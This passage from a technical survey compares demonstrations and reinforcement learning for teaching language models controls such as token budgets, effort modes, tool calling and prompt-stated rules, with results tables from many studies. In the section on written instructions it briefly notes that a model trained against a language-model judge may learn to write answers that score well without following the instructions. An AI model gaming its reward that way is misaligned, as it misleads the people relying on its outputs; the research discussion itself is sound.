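
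Developers have several partial remedies:

- **Resampling.** The developer discards groups with identical scores and keeps sampling until the batch is full. This avoids wasted updates, but the failed attempts still cost compute. At a 1% success rate, each useful group of eight takes about 100 attempts to find, and at 0.1% about 1,000.
- **Choosing easier problems.** Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, found that a 7B model's reward barely improved until they kept only the problems it had solved between one and four times in eight tries. A developer can drop a maths problem that is too hard, but can't drop the control setting that the training is supposed to teach.
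- **Partial credit.** *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a system for operations research problems, gives different scores to different degrees of failure, so a group of failures can still contain a best attempt. For a control, the developer has to be able to say what counts as halfway to obeying it.
- **Replay.** The same project also tried replacing one failed attempt in each all-wrong group with a stored success on the same prompt. That requires a success to store. After a 200-update comparison of this and two other remedies, the developers kept ordinary group averaging with partial credit.

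### How few demonstrations are enough to start

The most direct test of the starting problem comes from robotics. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, worked with OpenVLA-OFT, a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements as tokens. They fine-tuned it on 0, 100 or 1,000 demonstrations per task, then ran GRPO with one point for completing the task and nothing otherwise. These are the success rates on five simulated two-armed tasks:

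| Task | 100 demonstrations | Then RL | 1,000 demonstrations | Then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move can to pot | 9.4% | 51.6% | 28.1% | 61.2% |
| Place object on left | 7.8% | 25.0% | 37.5% | 45.3% |
| Place object on right | 7.8% | 27.2% | 28.7% | 37.5% |
| Place phone on stand | 10.1% | 18.8% | 17.1% | 39.6% |
| Pick up two bottles | 1.2% | 4.3% | 29.7% | 68.3% |
| Average | 7.3% | 25.4% | 28.2% | 50.4% |

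With no demonstrations, the model scored zero on every task before and after RL. It had already trained on a large collection of robot data, so pretraining on related behaviour was not enough.

Li and colleagues conclude that RL adds little when the starting success rate is below about 5%. The bottle task supports this, but it is the only task in the table that started between zero and 5%, so the exact threshold is uncertain. The group calculation also gives no reason to expect a sharp threshold. With groups of eight, about 9% of groups would be useful at a 1.2% success rate, compared with 45% at 7.3%, so learning at the lower rate should be slow at first, and a longer run might have done better.

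The success rate that the demonstrations produce is what matters, and very few demonstrations were enough on LIBERO, an easier benchmark with four sets of ten simulated household tasks. OpenVLA-OFT again started at zero. One demonstration per task raised its average success rate to 48.9%, and RL then raised it to 96.9%. SFT on all 500 demonstrations per set reached 91.0% alone and 99.1% when followed by RL. On the two-armed tasks, however, 100 demonstrations with RL reached 25.4%, slightly less than the 28.2% from 1,000 demonstrations alone.

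The two-armed experiments trained a separate model for each task, so they show whether RL can improve a behaviour but not whether it can connect that behaviour to a signal.

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) explain how RL can build on a behaviour that is rare but present. They trained small models from scratch to say whether a string of 50 bits contains an odd or even number of minus signs. A quarter of the training examples worked through the string step by step, and the rest gave only the answer. The models learned the step-by-step method but used it only about a quarter of the time, and otherwise guessed. When the most likely output was taken each time, they did no better than chance, even after about ten million examples. RL then brought them to 100% accuracy almost immediately.

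RL is fast here because its gains compound. In the simplest version, each round trains the model on its own correct outputs. Nearly all the step-by-step outputs are correct, compared with half of the guesses, so each round doubles the odds of a step-by-step output. If step-by-step outputs start at 1% of the total, they outnumber guesses after seven rounds, and if they start at 0.1%, after ten. More generally, Tsilivis and colleagues prove for a simplified model that the number of rounds needed grows only with $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, where $p$ is the share of step-by-step examples in the training data. If the behaviour is rare, the model still has to make many attempts in the first few rounds to produce any examples of it.

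RL sometimes failed when it began too early. The outputs got longer, but the model hadn't yet learned to carry out the steps correctly. A few demonstrations of a control could fail in the same way if the model learns to imitate how the behaviour looks before it can do it.

### INTELLECT-2: a control that started but didn't finish

INTELLECT-2 earned rewards easily but had not fully learned length control when training stopped. The company Prime Intellect trained this 32-billion-parameter model in 2025, using volunteers' computers around the world to generate the attempts. Training started from QwQ-32B, which could already reason at length, and used GRPO on 259,000 maths problems and 26,000 coding problems.

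The prompt and the reward followed L1's, with the same deduction per token. Instead of drawing targets from a continuous range, Jaghouar and colleagues used a few fixed values to make the control easier to learn, after checking that L1's method still worked with targets of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. They report two main runs:

- a short run, in the sense of output length, with targets of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens
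- a long run with targets of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000, 8,000 and 10,000 tokens

Each step used 256 prompts with 16 attempts at each. The trainer split these 4,096 attempts into eight updates. The attempts came from weights at least two steps old, because sending new weights to the volunteers took about 14 minutes. This delay probably did little harm, since delays of up to four steps didn't slow learning in an earlier test with a 1.5B model.

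In both runs, the reward for correct answers rose significantly. The length penalty fell, but much more slowly than in earlier experiments with 1.5B and 7B models. The runs ended before the model could follow a token budget precisely, so Jaghouar and colleagues tested the model only with the 10,000-token target. It scored 78.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 76.6% for QwQ-32B, and 64.9% on AIME 2025, compared with 64.8%. Its score on a test of following written instructions dropped from 83.4% to 81.5%.

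They don't know why the control was slow to develop, and suggest that a heavier length penalty might have helped. But the same deduction per token had been enough for L1, so the penalty was not obviously too light. Another possible reason is that QwQ-32B had already been through a lot of RL, which may have made its behavior harder to change. It was also less stable to train than another 32B model with the same pretraining.

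The shape of the reward may have contributed as well. Suppose the model writes two correct answers of 8,000 and 10,000 tokens:

| Target | Penalty at 8,000 tokens | Penalty at 10,000 tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| 4,000 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

GRPO uses only the differences in reward within a group of outputs. When every output is longer than every target, those differences are the same whatever number is in the prompt, so the model learns only to write less. It can start to learn what the number means only once some outputs are shorter than some of the targets. INTELLECT-2 allowed sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, so many outputs in its run with short targets may have been longer than every target. The check of L1's method had a maximum of 4,000 tokens, which kept outputs near the targets from the beginning. This difference would help explain a lack of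 separation between targets in INTELLECT-2, but not why the penalty fell slowly, since writing less on every problem would have reduced it.

Even with 4,096 attempts per step and a reward on every attempt, a model may not learn a precise control within a short run. This result doesn't rule out large models learning one from reward alone.

### Counting demonstrations against attempts

The clearest published comparison of how many samples each method needs on the same tasks is *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018), which trained small networks from scratch to follow instructions such as "put the red ball next to the box on your left" in a simulated grid of rooms. A hand-written program provided the demonstrations, and the RL agents got a reward only for completing the instruction. The table shows how many thousands of demonstrations or RL episodes it took to reach 99%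 success. The last column compares the midpoints of the ranges.

| Level | Demonstrations (thousands) | RL attempts (thousands) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball, grey distractors | 8.4–12.4 | 15.9–17.4 | 1.6 |
| Go to the red ball, any distractors | 50–62 | 261–334 | 5.3 |
| Go to a named object | 149–193 | 903–1,114 | 5.9 |
| Pick up an object by location | 204–241 | 1,447–1,643 | 6.9 |
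| Put one object next to another | 245–323 | 2,186–2,727 | 8.7 |
| Go to a named object in a maze | 341–409 | 816–1,964 | 3.7 |

RL needed about two to nine times as many samples. A demonstration in the single-room levels is only 5 to 12 actions long, so it contains far less information than a reasoning trace, which may be why the gap is much smaller than the information argument might suggest. RL could also learn from scratch here, presumably because an agent moving randomly in a small room sometimes reaches the right object.

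The ratios depend heavily on the source of the demonstrations, the learner's earlier training and the network. When the demonstrations came from an agent already trained with RL, the first level took about 1,500 to 2,100 of them instead of at least 8,400, perhaps because the learner had the same kind of network as the demonstrator and could copy it more easily. An agent that had first learned to go to named objects needed 71,000 to 89,000 demonstrations to learn to pick things up by location, compared with more than 200,000 without that earlier training. *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) made RL up to three times as sample-efficient with minor changes to the network. Modern language models know most of these words before any such training, so the absolute numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

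No comparably direct count exists for language-model controls among the studies described so far. Their budgets look like this, with two runs that taught no control included for scale:

| Training | What it taught | Demonstrations of the control | RL attempts | Tokens generated in RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and colleagues | one new word | 2,100 | none | none |
| *Path-Lock Expert* | reasoning on or off | 54,000 | none | none |
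| *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* | reasoning on or off | 140,000 | none | none |
| INTELLECT-2 | token targets, maths and coding | none | 4,096 per step | about 25 million per step* |
| Inkling | effort scale and other skills | undisclosed | over 30 million | – |
| Morris and colleagues | school maths, no control | none | 90,000 | at most 370 million |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | reasoning, no control | none | 5.3 million | – |

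*For the long run, if outputs matched the average target of 6,000 tokens.

Mixed recipes fall in between. ThinkDial, for example, used 6,000 demonstrations of its modes before RL.

The runs in the table differ in almost everything besides method, so they can't settle which method needs fewer samples, even though demonstrations seem to be far ahead. INTELLECT-2 and Inkling were also learning to solve problems, and nobody can say what share of their attempts went towards learning the control. The controls also differ in difficulty, since a word that means "answer in one sentence" is much simpler to learn than a scale of token targets. The studies also stopped at different standards. Training on 140,000 examples gave a fairly clean off switch on maths, while INTELLECT-2 stopped before its control was precise.

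The units also differ, because SFT can reuse a demonstration over several passes, whereas RL usually discards an attempt after one or a few updates. The table also leaves out the work of writing and filtering the demonstrations. Counting tokens helps only a little. At 25 tokens per sentence, all 2,100 examples for Hewitt and colleagues' single-sentence word would total about 50,000 tokens, a five-hundredth of the tokens in one INTELLECT-2 step, but most of that gap comes from the length of the outputs. A fair test would teach the same control to the same starting model both ways, count every token any model generates in the process, and compare how well each version follows the control at equal token counts.

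## Demonstrations first, then reward

ThinkDial, by He and colleagues, comes closest to such a test. They taught three effort modes to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with demonstrations followed by RL, then repeated the training without the mode demonstrations and again without RL. The full training had the highest average score on all three maths benchmarks. Demonstrations alone did better than RL alone on the two hard benchmarks and worse on the easy one.

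### How ThinkDial teaches its modes

The high-mode demonstrations are about 2,200 complete reasoning traces, averaging 9,440 tokens. For the medium-mode demonstrations, He and colleagues cut traces to half their length, and for low mode, to a quarter. They add a sentence to mark the end of the reasoning, generate a new answer from what is left, and keep the example only if the answer is correct and the text is still coherent. The low-mode set also includes 800 problems with no reasoning from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems.

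SFT uses these 6,000 examples together with the 12,000 ordinary traces. RL then runs for 95 steps in high mode, with no reward for length, and for another 40 steps in all three modes with a length term. In each group of outputs, an output of $\ell$ tokens gets a length score of

$$\lambda=0.5-\frac{\ell-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}$$

so the shortest output in the group scores 0.5 and the longest −0.5. The reward adds $\alpha\lambda$ to the point for a correct answer, where $\alpha$ is 1 in low mode, 0.5 in medium and 0 in high. The shortest correct answer therefore earns 1.5 points in low mode and 1.25 in medium, while in high mode every correct answer earns 1. A wrong answer can lose points for length but can't gain any for being short. Another term penalises reasoning that spills over into the answer.

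He and colleagues compare each mode with a reference model that had ordinary reasoning SFT and RL but never learned the modes. High mode's score is the percentage of the reference accuracy that it keeps. The other two modes' scores average the percentage of accuracy kept and the percentage of tokens saved, so a mode that keeps 90% of the accuracy with half the tokens scores 70.

| Version | AIME 2024: low | medium | high | average | GSM8K: low | medium | high | average |
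|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, then RL | 63.4 | 68.3 | 108.4 | 80.0 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 100.8 | 99.6 |
| RL without mode demonstrations | 59.5 | 68.1 | 84.7 | 70.8 | 93.9 | 94.6 | 99.0 | 95.8 |
| Demonstrations only | 66.0 | 60.7 | 93.1 | 73.3 | 61.1 | 73.9 | 99.8 | 78.3 |
| No first RL phase | 48.6 | 64.6 | 95.5 | 69.6 | 98.4 | 95.6 | 100.5 | 98.2 |

On AIME 2025 the averages are 78.3, 68.8, 74.8 and 65.3, in the same order.

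Even the full recipe didn't reach all of its targets. Low mode is meant to save 75% of the tokens and lose less than 15% of the accuracy, which would give a score of at least 80. It scored 63.4 on AIME 2024 and 57.1 on AIME 2025.

### Interference between modes

Without mode demonstrations, high mode kept only 84.7% of the reference accuracy on AIME 2024, although its prompt allows unlimited time. He and colleagues attribute the loss to interference between the modes, with the length rewards for low and medium modes also damaging high mode.

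In the earlier example with two behaviours, half of the requests called for each behaviour, so RL's effects on the model's general tendency cancelled out. In ThinkDial they don't cancel out, because the reward favours short outputs in low and medium modes and has no length term in high mode. If the model responds to the three prompts in much the same way at first, much of what it learns in low mode carries over to high mode, where only a loss of accuracy counteracts it. Demonstrations make the model's outputs differ between prompts before the length reward starts, so less carries over.

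This also explains most of the reversal between benchmarks. AIME problems need long reasoning, so interference in high mode hurts accuracy. On AIME 2024, high mode scored 8.4 points lower with RL alone than with demonstrations alone, the largest difference between the two methods in any mode. On GSM8K, high mode scored about 99 with either method, because shortening the reasoning barely lowers accuracy on easy problems. The difference in average score there comes from the low and medium modes, where RL directly rewards the model for using fewer tokens.

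If accuracy on GSM8K stayed at the reference level, the low-mode scores would mean that RL alone saved 88% of the tokens and demonstrations alone saved only 22%. The 22% would be surprising, because the demonstrations included 800 GSM8K examples with no reasoning. The score combines accuracy and token use, so we can't tell from it whether the model trained only on demonstrations reasoned for too long or answered badly.

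The reward may barely distinguish low mode from medium on easy problems. The GRPO variant from He et al. divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the multiplier on the length score whenever every answer in a group is correct. If training kept such groups, it pushed both modes equally towards short outputs. The two modes do score within a point of each other on GSM8K, both with the full recipe and without mode demonstrations.

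The comparison has several limitations. The version without mode demonstrations had 12,000 SFT examples instead of 18,000, so the amount of data differed as well as the content. It also had only 40 steps with a length reward, whereas L1 trained for 700 steps and e1 for 1,000, and both learned to separate their settings without demonstrations. The demonstrations-only version did not get the 95 steps of ordinary maths RL, so some of its lower accuracy is unrelated to the control. All the results come from one starting model and from modes described in plain English, which probably helped RL alone.

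Leaving out the first RL phase hurt AIME 2024 results about as much as leaving out the mode demonstrations. Low mode lost the most, falling from 63.4 to 48.6, while high mode fell from 108.4 to 95.5. The order of the rewards therefore also seems to matter, because a model that first learns to solve the problems has more accuracy to keep when it learns to be brief.

More demonstrations did not improve the recipe. He and colleagues doubled the mode demonstrations to 12,000, kept the 12,000 ordinary traces, and ran the first RL phase again. The model's best accuracy dropped noticeably on medium and hard questions, and its reasoning got much shorter in every mode, including high. The data mix may be the reason, because two thirds of the mode demonstrations contain shortened reasoning, and doubling them raised the share of shortened traces in the SFT set from about 22% to 33%.

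### Budgets from long to short

*BudgetThinker* also found that RL improves on demonstrations. The prompt states a token budget, and the system inserts special tokens into the reasoning at each eighth of that budget. These reminders compensate for SFT only weakly training the model to keep using a signal later in the output. The researchers made their demonstrations by relabelling existing solutions, setting each one's budget to its length rounded up to the next multiple of 50.

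On MATH500, the model trained with both SFT and RL was more accurate than the SFT-only model at every budget tested. The experiment didn't include an RL-only model, so it shows what RL adds to SFT but not whether RL needed the demonstrations.

The RL stage reduces the token budget in steps, on the theory that short complete solutions are harder to produce than long ones. It starts at 6,000 tokens, drops to 4,000, 3,000 and then 2,000, and ends with a random mixture of all four. The table shows how often the 1.5B model finished within its budget on MATH500 and how many problems it solved.

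| After RL with budgets of | Within 2,000 | Within 4,000 | Within 10,000 | Accuracy at 2,000 | Accuracy at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 47.0% | 67.8% | 85.6% | 79.6% | 84.6% |
| then 4,000 | 62.8% | 78.6% | 93.8% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| then 3,000 | 66.4% | 84.6% | 95.4% | 80.0% | 87.2% |
| then 2,000 | 86.8% | 95.4% | 98.6% | 83.6% | 85.2% |
| then a mixture | 79.8% | 95.4% | 97.2% | 81.6% | 87.4% |

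After 41,000 demonstrations and a first round of RL, the model still overran a 2,000-token budget on more than half of the problems. Performance at that budget improved most when RL trained with it directly, but seven points of that gain were lost with the final mixture. The settings therefore still compete somewhat, even after a warm start.

The researchers also conclude that training on small budgets temporarily reduces accuracy at large ones. The evidence for this is weak. With 500 problems and one answer to each, a score near 85% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so changes of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

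### When the model writes the signal itself

In the systems described so far, a user or developer sets the mode, but *Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025) has the model choose. The model starts each output with one of two tokens, one for a short answer and one for long reasoning, and continues in that style. A developer can still force a mode by inserting its token.

The warm start taught a 1.5B model that already reasoned at length what the control tokens mean. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the long answers, and a small maths model wrote short answers to the same questions. After training the model on their smallest dataset, of about 97,000 examples, Fang and colleagues forced each control token on MATH500. The model averaged 6,780 tokens and solved 83% of the problems in long mode, and averaged 1,004 tokens and solved 72% in short mode. A dataset of a million examples gave almost the same results,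 with averages of 6,209 and 989 tokens.

RL then had to teach the model when to use each mode. A correct short answer earned 1 point, a correct long one slightly less, and a wrong answer −1. With ordinary GRPO, training collapsed. Within 120 updates, fewer than ten of the 1,024 outputs per step were long.

The cause lies in how GRPO averages over an output. If the mode token is followed by $T$ other tokens, the output contributes

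$$\frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathcal{L}_t$$

to the objective, where $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the mode token's term. The choice of mode therefore gets a weight of $1/(T+1)$, which shrinks as the output gets longer. Fang and colleagues replaced this with

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_0+\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_t$$

and set $\alpha$ to 1/1000, so that the mode token's weight no longer depends on length.

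| Tokens after the mode token | Weight in ordinary GRPO | Weight after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0020 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

In ordinary GRPO, a short output has about 20 times as much influence on the choice of mode as a long one. The correction halves the short output's weight and multiplies the long output's weight by ten.

A short answer counts 20 times as much as a long one whether it is right or wrong, so the imbalance alone doesn't determine which mode the model learns to prefer. But correct answers tend to be shorter than wrong ones. If correct short answers average 400 tokens and wrong ones 800, each success counts about twice as much as each failure, which favours the short mode more than its accuracy justifies. The same effect occurs in long mode, but it is weaker because all the weights there are much smaller. The small bonus for short answers also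 favours the short mode.

With the correction, the model at first used long reasoning more often, because its long answers were more accurate, and then moved easier questions to the short mode as its short answers improved. By the end it used long reasoning on every AIME 2024 problem, 52% of MATH500 and 13% of GSM8K. On MATH500 it averaged 2,555 tokens, less than half as many as the starting model, and its accuracy fell from 86% to 82%. A much heavier weight of 0.5 made it settle on a mode sooner, but Fang and colleagues warn that settling too quickly will send questions to long mode before the model has learned to answer them briefly.

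This failure can occur only when the model writes the signal itself. When the signal is in the prompt, RL doesn't train the model to produce it, so there is no mode token whose weight could shrink.

In *AdaCtrl*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in which the output begins with an "Easy" or "Hard" tag. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,000 short answers to easy problems, written by the model itself, and 4,000 long answers to hard ones, written by DeepSeek-R1. They then used RL to reward correct answers, short answers under the "Easy" tag, and tags that matched the model's success rate. A problem counted as easy if the model solved it in more than 62.5% of its attempts.

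SFT taught the model to write the tags, and RL taught it to use them better. After SFT, the model labelled at least three quarters of the AIME problems easy. After RL, it labelled fewer than 2% of them easy, compared with 76% of the MATH500 problems.

The demonstrations also had a lasting effect on length. Huang and colleagues ran RL from two starting points, with a reward for correct answers and nothing else. One model had seen the mixture of short and long answers, and the other had seen only long answers from DeepSeek-R1:

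| Demonstrations before RL | MATH500: accuracy | MATH500: tokens | GSM8K: accuracy | GSM8K: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and long | 73.0% | 3,798 | 90.7% | 370 |
| Long only | 66.8% | 8,422 | 88.9% | 3,897 |

After the same RL, the second model still wrote ten times as much on GSM8K. When the reward ignores length, RL largely preserves the answer length the model learned in SFT, so the demonstrations can still determine it well after SFT.

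Users can also force a tag. In the fully trained model, answers on MATH500 averaged 653 tokens under "Easy" and 5,960 under "Hard", with nearly the same accuracy (70.8% and 71.2%). Huang and colleagues did not include a version that learned the tags through RL alone in their comparison, so it is unclear how much of this difference in length depended on the demonstrations.

### Rewarding each mode separately

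Interference comes from training several modes in one model at the same time. *ORBIT* (Liang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) avoided it by reversing the usual order. It first used RL to produce a specialist for each mode, then trained one model to imitate the specialists.

They began with the reasoning model Qwen3-4B and ran RL with a limit of 32,000 tokens per output. They kept a copy of the model, halved the limit, continued training, and repeated this until they had specialists for 32,000, 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens. Halving keeps the steps comparable because, if output lengths follow a power law, each halving multiplies the share of outputs over the limit by the same factor.

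To combine the specialists, Liang and colleagues averaged their weights. The merged model then answered questions under four different system prompts, and learned to match the token probabilities of the specialist for each prompt. On AIME 2024, the result was a well-separated control:

| Mode | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 59.7% | 3,300 |
| Medium | 69.5% | 6,600 |
| High | 75.0% | 9,600 |
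| Extra-high | 82.6% | 15,500 |
| Starting model | 81.6% | 20,100 |

For comparison, they trained all four modes together with RL, using the same prompts and limits and starting from the 32,000-token specialist. The medium, high and extra-high modes became nearly identical. They also compared this run with the full method by total training tokens, which is fairer than counting steps.

The reward probably contributed to the collapse as much as the joint training did. An output that ran past its limit failed, and any correct output within the limit earned the same reward. A correct answer of 3,000 tokens therefore earned the full reward in all four modes, and writing more helped only if it solved more problems. L1's exact-length reward also penalises answers that are too short, and SABER's four modes came out in the right order after joint RL with a reward that included a minimum length. So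 the collapse doesn't show that RL can't teach several modes together.

Liang and colleagues also tried the last step with ordinary demonstrations. They sampled answers from the specialists in advance and trained the merged model on them. This model did only slightly worse than the one that learned from its own outputs. They suggest that this worked because the specialists and the student came from the same model and training data, so the demonstrations were already close to what the student would write. Demonstrations from an unrelated model might not work as well. With this approach, people don't have to write or cut examples for each mode, but each mode needs its own stage of RL.

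Joint RL can even help both modes after a suitable SFT stage. In *MiniCPM-V 4.5*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8B image and video model with SFT that included long reasoning examples, then switched randomly between short and long modes during RL. With a third as many long-mode samples, the model matched the best long-mode performance of a version trained only in long mode. This recipe had two modes instead of four, which may have made them easier to keep separate.

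Training on demonstrations before RL remains common. In *Valley3*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used 1.1 million demonstrations at three effort levels to prepare a model for online shopping, then ran RL on 100,000 questions. The demonstrations came from another model, so they had the model they were training rewrite them in a style closer to its own. For RL, they chose questions separately at each effort level, keeping those the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, so that most groups at each level were likely to contain both successes and failures.

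### New tokens that have to carry information

All of these systems use readable prompts or start from demonstrations. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) tested RL alone on tokens that meant nothing to the model at first. It added 64 new tokens with random embeddings and had models write sequences of up to 128 of them in place of ordinary reasoning. The paper is a rare comparison of all three training options on new symbols, although the tokens aren't a control interface because the model writes them for its own use.

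The warm start has two alternating steps:

1. The model reads a question, a written solution and a string of the new tokens, and learns to give the answer. The researchers block the answer from reading the written solution directly, so anything useful in the solution has to pass through the new tokens.
2. The model writes its own string of new tokens from the question alone, and learns to give the correct answer after it.

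The researchers went through these steps three times. In the RL stage, another language model scored the outputs, and training continued for a million attempts. These are the scores on MATH500:

| Model | Before training | RL only | Warm start only | Warm start, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 82.4% | 82.0% | 88.0% | 90.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 83.2% | 81.0% | 86.2% | 89.8% |
| Granite 4.0 Micro | 71.4% | 70.0% | 71.8% | 74.4% |

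RL alone left every model slightly below its starting accuracy, including on tests of general instruction-following and multi-fact questions. It partly worked for Qwen3-8B, which kept nearly all of its MATH500 accuracy while its output fell from 1,205 tokens to 118. The same RL after a warm start raised accuracy by two to four points.

The system forced the models to produce the tokens, so a lack of attempts wasn't the problem. One string of meaningless tokens is probably about as useless as another, so the model can learn very little from differences in score within a group about which tokens to choose. Teaching a "low effort" token is easier because the token only has to select a behaviour the model already has, and the reward can depend directly on whether it does.

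The size of the warm start's advantage is also uncertain. The warm start used 600,000 examples with written solutions, and some of what the model learned was unrelated to the new tokens. Plain SFT on questions and answers, without any reasoning, brought Qwen3-8B to 85.8%, more than half of the way from 82.4% to 88.0%.

An earlier study, *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (2020), compared the two orders in small agents that describe objects or pictures to each other and earn a reward when the listener picks the right one. Agents that first imitated human language and then practised with each other did better than agents trained in the opposite order. Agents that practise first can develop a private code that works between them but doesn't match human language, and imitation then has to undo it. A control taught by reward is less prone to this problem,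 because the developer decides which behaviour earns the reward under each setting.

### Tool use, where reward alone did as well

The strongest evidence that RL does not require a warm start comes from training models to call external tools, such as search engines and calculators. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) trained four models with GRPO and found that RL without earlier SFT consistently gave the best results. Its method improved on the base models by 17% and on SFT models by 15%. *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used 5,518 reasoning traces from a stronger model to compare SFT, RL, and SFT followed by RL, and found that adding SFT before RL did not necessarily beat RL alone.

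Both groups explained the format in the prompt. Qian and colleagues told the model where to put the reasoning, the tool call and the reply, and how to write a call. The starting models could already follow instructions, so they could presumably produce some valid calls before training.

Qian and colleagues also gave partial credit. Their score adds up matches in tool names, parameter names and parameter values, and rescales the total to run from −3 to 3, with another point for the right format. Suppose the correct call uses one tool with two parameters, and the model gets everything right except one value. The call gets three of four possible match points, so it earns $6\times\tfrac34-3=1.5$, plus 1 for format. Zhang and colleagues' reward requires an exact match, so this call would get zero. They found that this simpler reward worked best in their own tests. Partial credit may help when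 the model starts out weak, but it isn't always necessary.

Demonstrations can also teach the wrong thing. In an example from Qian and colleagues, a model trained on long reasoning traces copied phrases such as "but wait", reasoned too much about a tool, and failed to reject one that didn't fit the request. SFT also treats a call as an error if its parameters are in a different order from the demonstration, even though the call works just as well. Zhang and colleagues' reward accepts any order. *MATCH* (2026) describes imitation as generalising poorly to unfamiliar tools.

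These tool-use results apply only partly to controls. A tool-use model learns one way of working for every request, so it has no settings that could interfere with each other. ThinkDial's modes require different behaviour on the same question, and that is where the demonstrations helped most. The tool-use results are more relevant to a control that a prompt can describe fully and that the model already follows some of the time.

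Developers disagree even about tools. *ToolVision* (2026) trains models to use tools on images. It takes the view that RL could discover new behaviour in principle, but in practice mostly refines behaviour that SFT has already made possible. Before RL, its developers count how often the model solves each question with and without tools. The reward then favours tool calls only on questions where tools had already helped.

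## Written instructions as the control

A written instruction usually affects a model's output even before the model is trained to follow it, and that training can strengthen or destroy the effect. BabyAI's small networks learned every word from scratch, so they had no earlier understanding that training could destroy.

Users can also combine instructions. A model that understands "answer in French" and "use under 50 words" can try to do both, even if it has never seen the two together, so developers don't have to demonstrate every combination, which would be impossible. But obedience is harder to score, because a program can count tokens but can't reliably tell whether an answer is tactful. Researchers mostly avoid this problem by training on instructions that a program can check. *VerIF* (2025) also uses a language model, QwQ-32B, as a judge. The risk with a judge is that the model being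 trained may learn to write answers that score well without following the instructions.

### Training under a single rule

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on two tasks, each with one rule, then changed the rule in the prompt.

- In a card game, the model combines the values of four playing cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test.
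- In a navigation task, the model follows written directions through a city and picks an action at each step. It turned by compass direction ("north") in training and by relative direction ("slightly left") in the test.

They first fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on demonstrations, then trained it further with either more SFT or RL, using equal compute for each. The table shows the share of card games solved and the share of navigation steps that were correct under the new rules.

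| Task | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

On every task, RL improved performance slightly and SFT reduced it. The most striking result is SFT's drop from 80.8% to 1.3%. Guessing among the six permitted actions would have scored higher, so the model was making a systematic error.

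The card results are weaker evidence. RL gained only three or four points there, and the gains depended on letting the model retry after a program had checked its answer. With one check the gain was about half a point, and with ten it was six. The sample prompt that Chu and colleagues print for the new rule also contradicts itself. It first gives the face cards' values as 11, 12 and 13, but its description of the output format gives them as 10. If the real test prompts had the same error, it would have lowered the scores of all the models.

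RL still needed SFT first. When Chu and colleagues ran RL on the text card game without it, every run failed. The starting model rambled instead of giving an equation in the required format, so the scorer had nothing useful to reward. But RL could not repair a navigation model that had trained on demonstrations for so long that it got fewer than 1% of steps right under the new rule. SFT therefore has to teach the format but stop before the model loses its ability to apply the written rule.

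### Varying the rule in the demonstrations

Chu and colleagues blame the memorising on SFT itself rather than on the data. They tried demonstrations that included mistakes and corrections, and the model still did worse under the new rule. But those demonstrations also used only one rule.

If kings always count as 10 in training, then "a king is 10" and "a king is whatever the prompt gives" fit every demonstration equally well. The rule in the prompt never helps to predict the output, so the SFT loss doesn't favor using it. RL trained under the same fixed rule, so it can't have taught the model to use the rule through any difference in reward either. More likely, RL did less damage than SFT to an ability the model already had. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which RL left models closer to their starting point than SFT did.

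Lin and colleagues reproduced the collapse in the card game and in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. As SFT continued, success under new instructions typically rose briefly and then fell to almost zero. The only exception was Qwen2.5-7B on the card game.

A fake test checked what the models were doing. The prompt gave a new rule, such as using 1 to 4 for the four moves, but the scorer accepted only the old words "up", "down", "left" and "right". Success in this test closely followed success on the original task, except for Qwen2.5-7B on the card game. The models could still solve the puzzles but were ignoring the new instruction.

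Lin and colleagues fixed the problem by changing the rule from one demonstration to the next. In Sokoban, they named the moves with four random words in each example and listed those names in the prompt. In the card game, they used several sets of values for the face cards. SFT then did much better under rules absent from training, success in the fake test collapsed as it should, and performance on the original tasks barely changed. L1's random token targets serve the same purpose.

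Training on varied rules did not prepare the models for harder puzzles. Lin and colleagues also needed demonstrations with written reasoning, and with both, SFT matched or beat RL on their tasks. But the reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that they had trained with RL on each task, and they kept only its correct answers.

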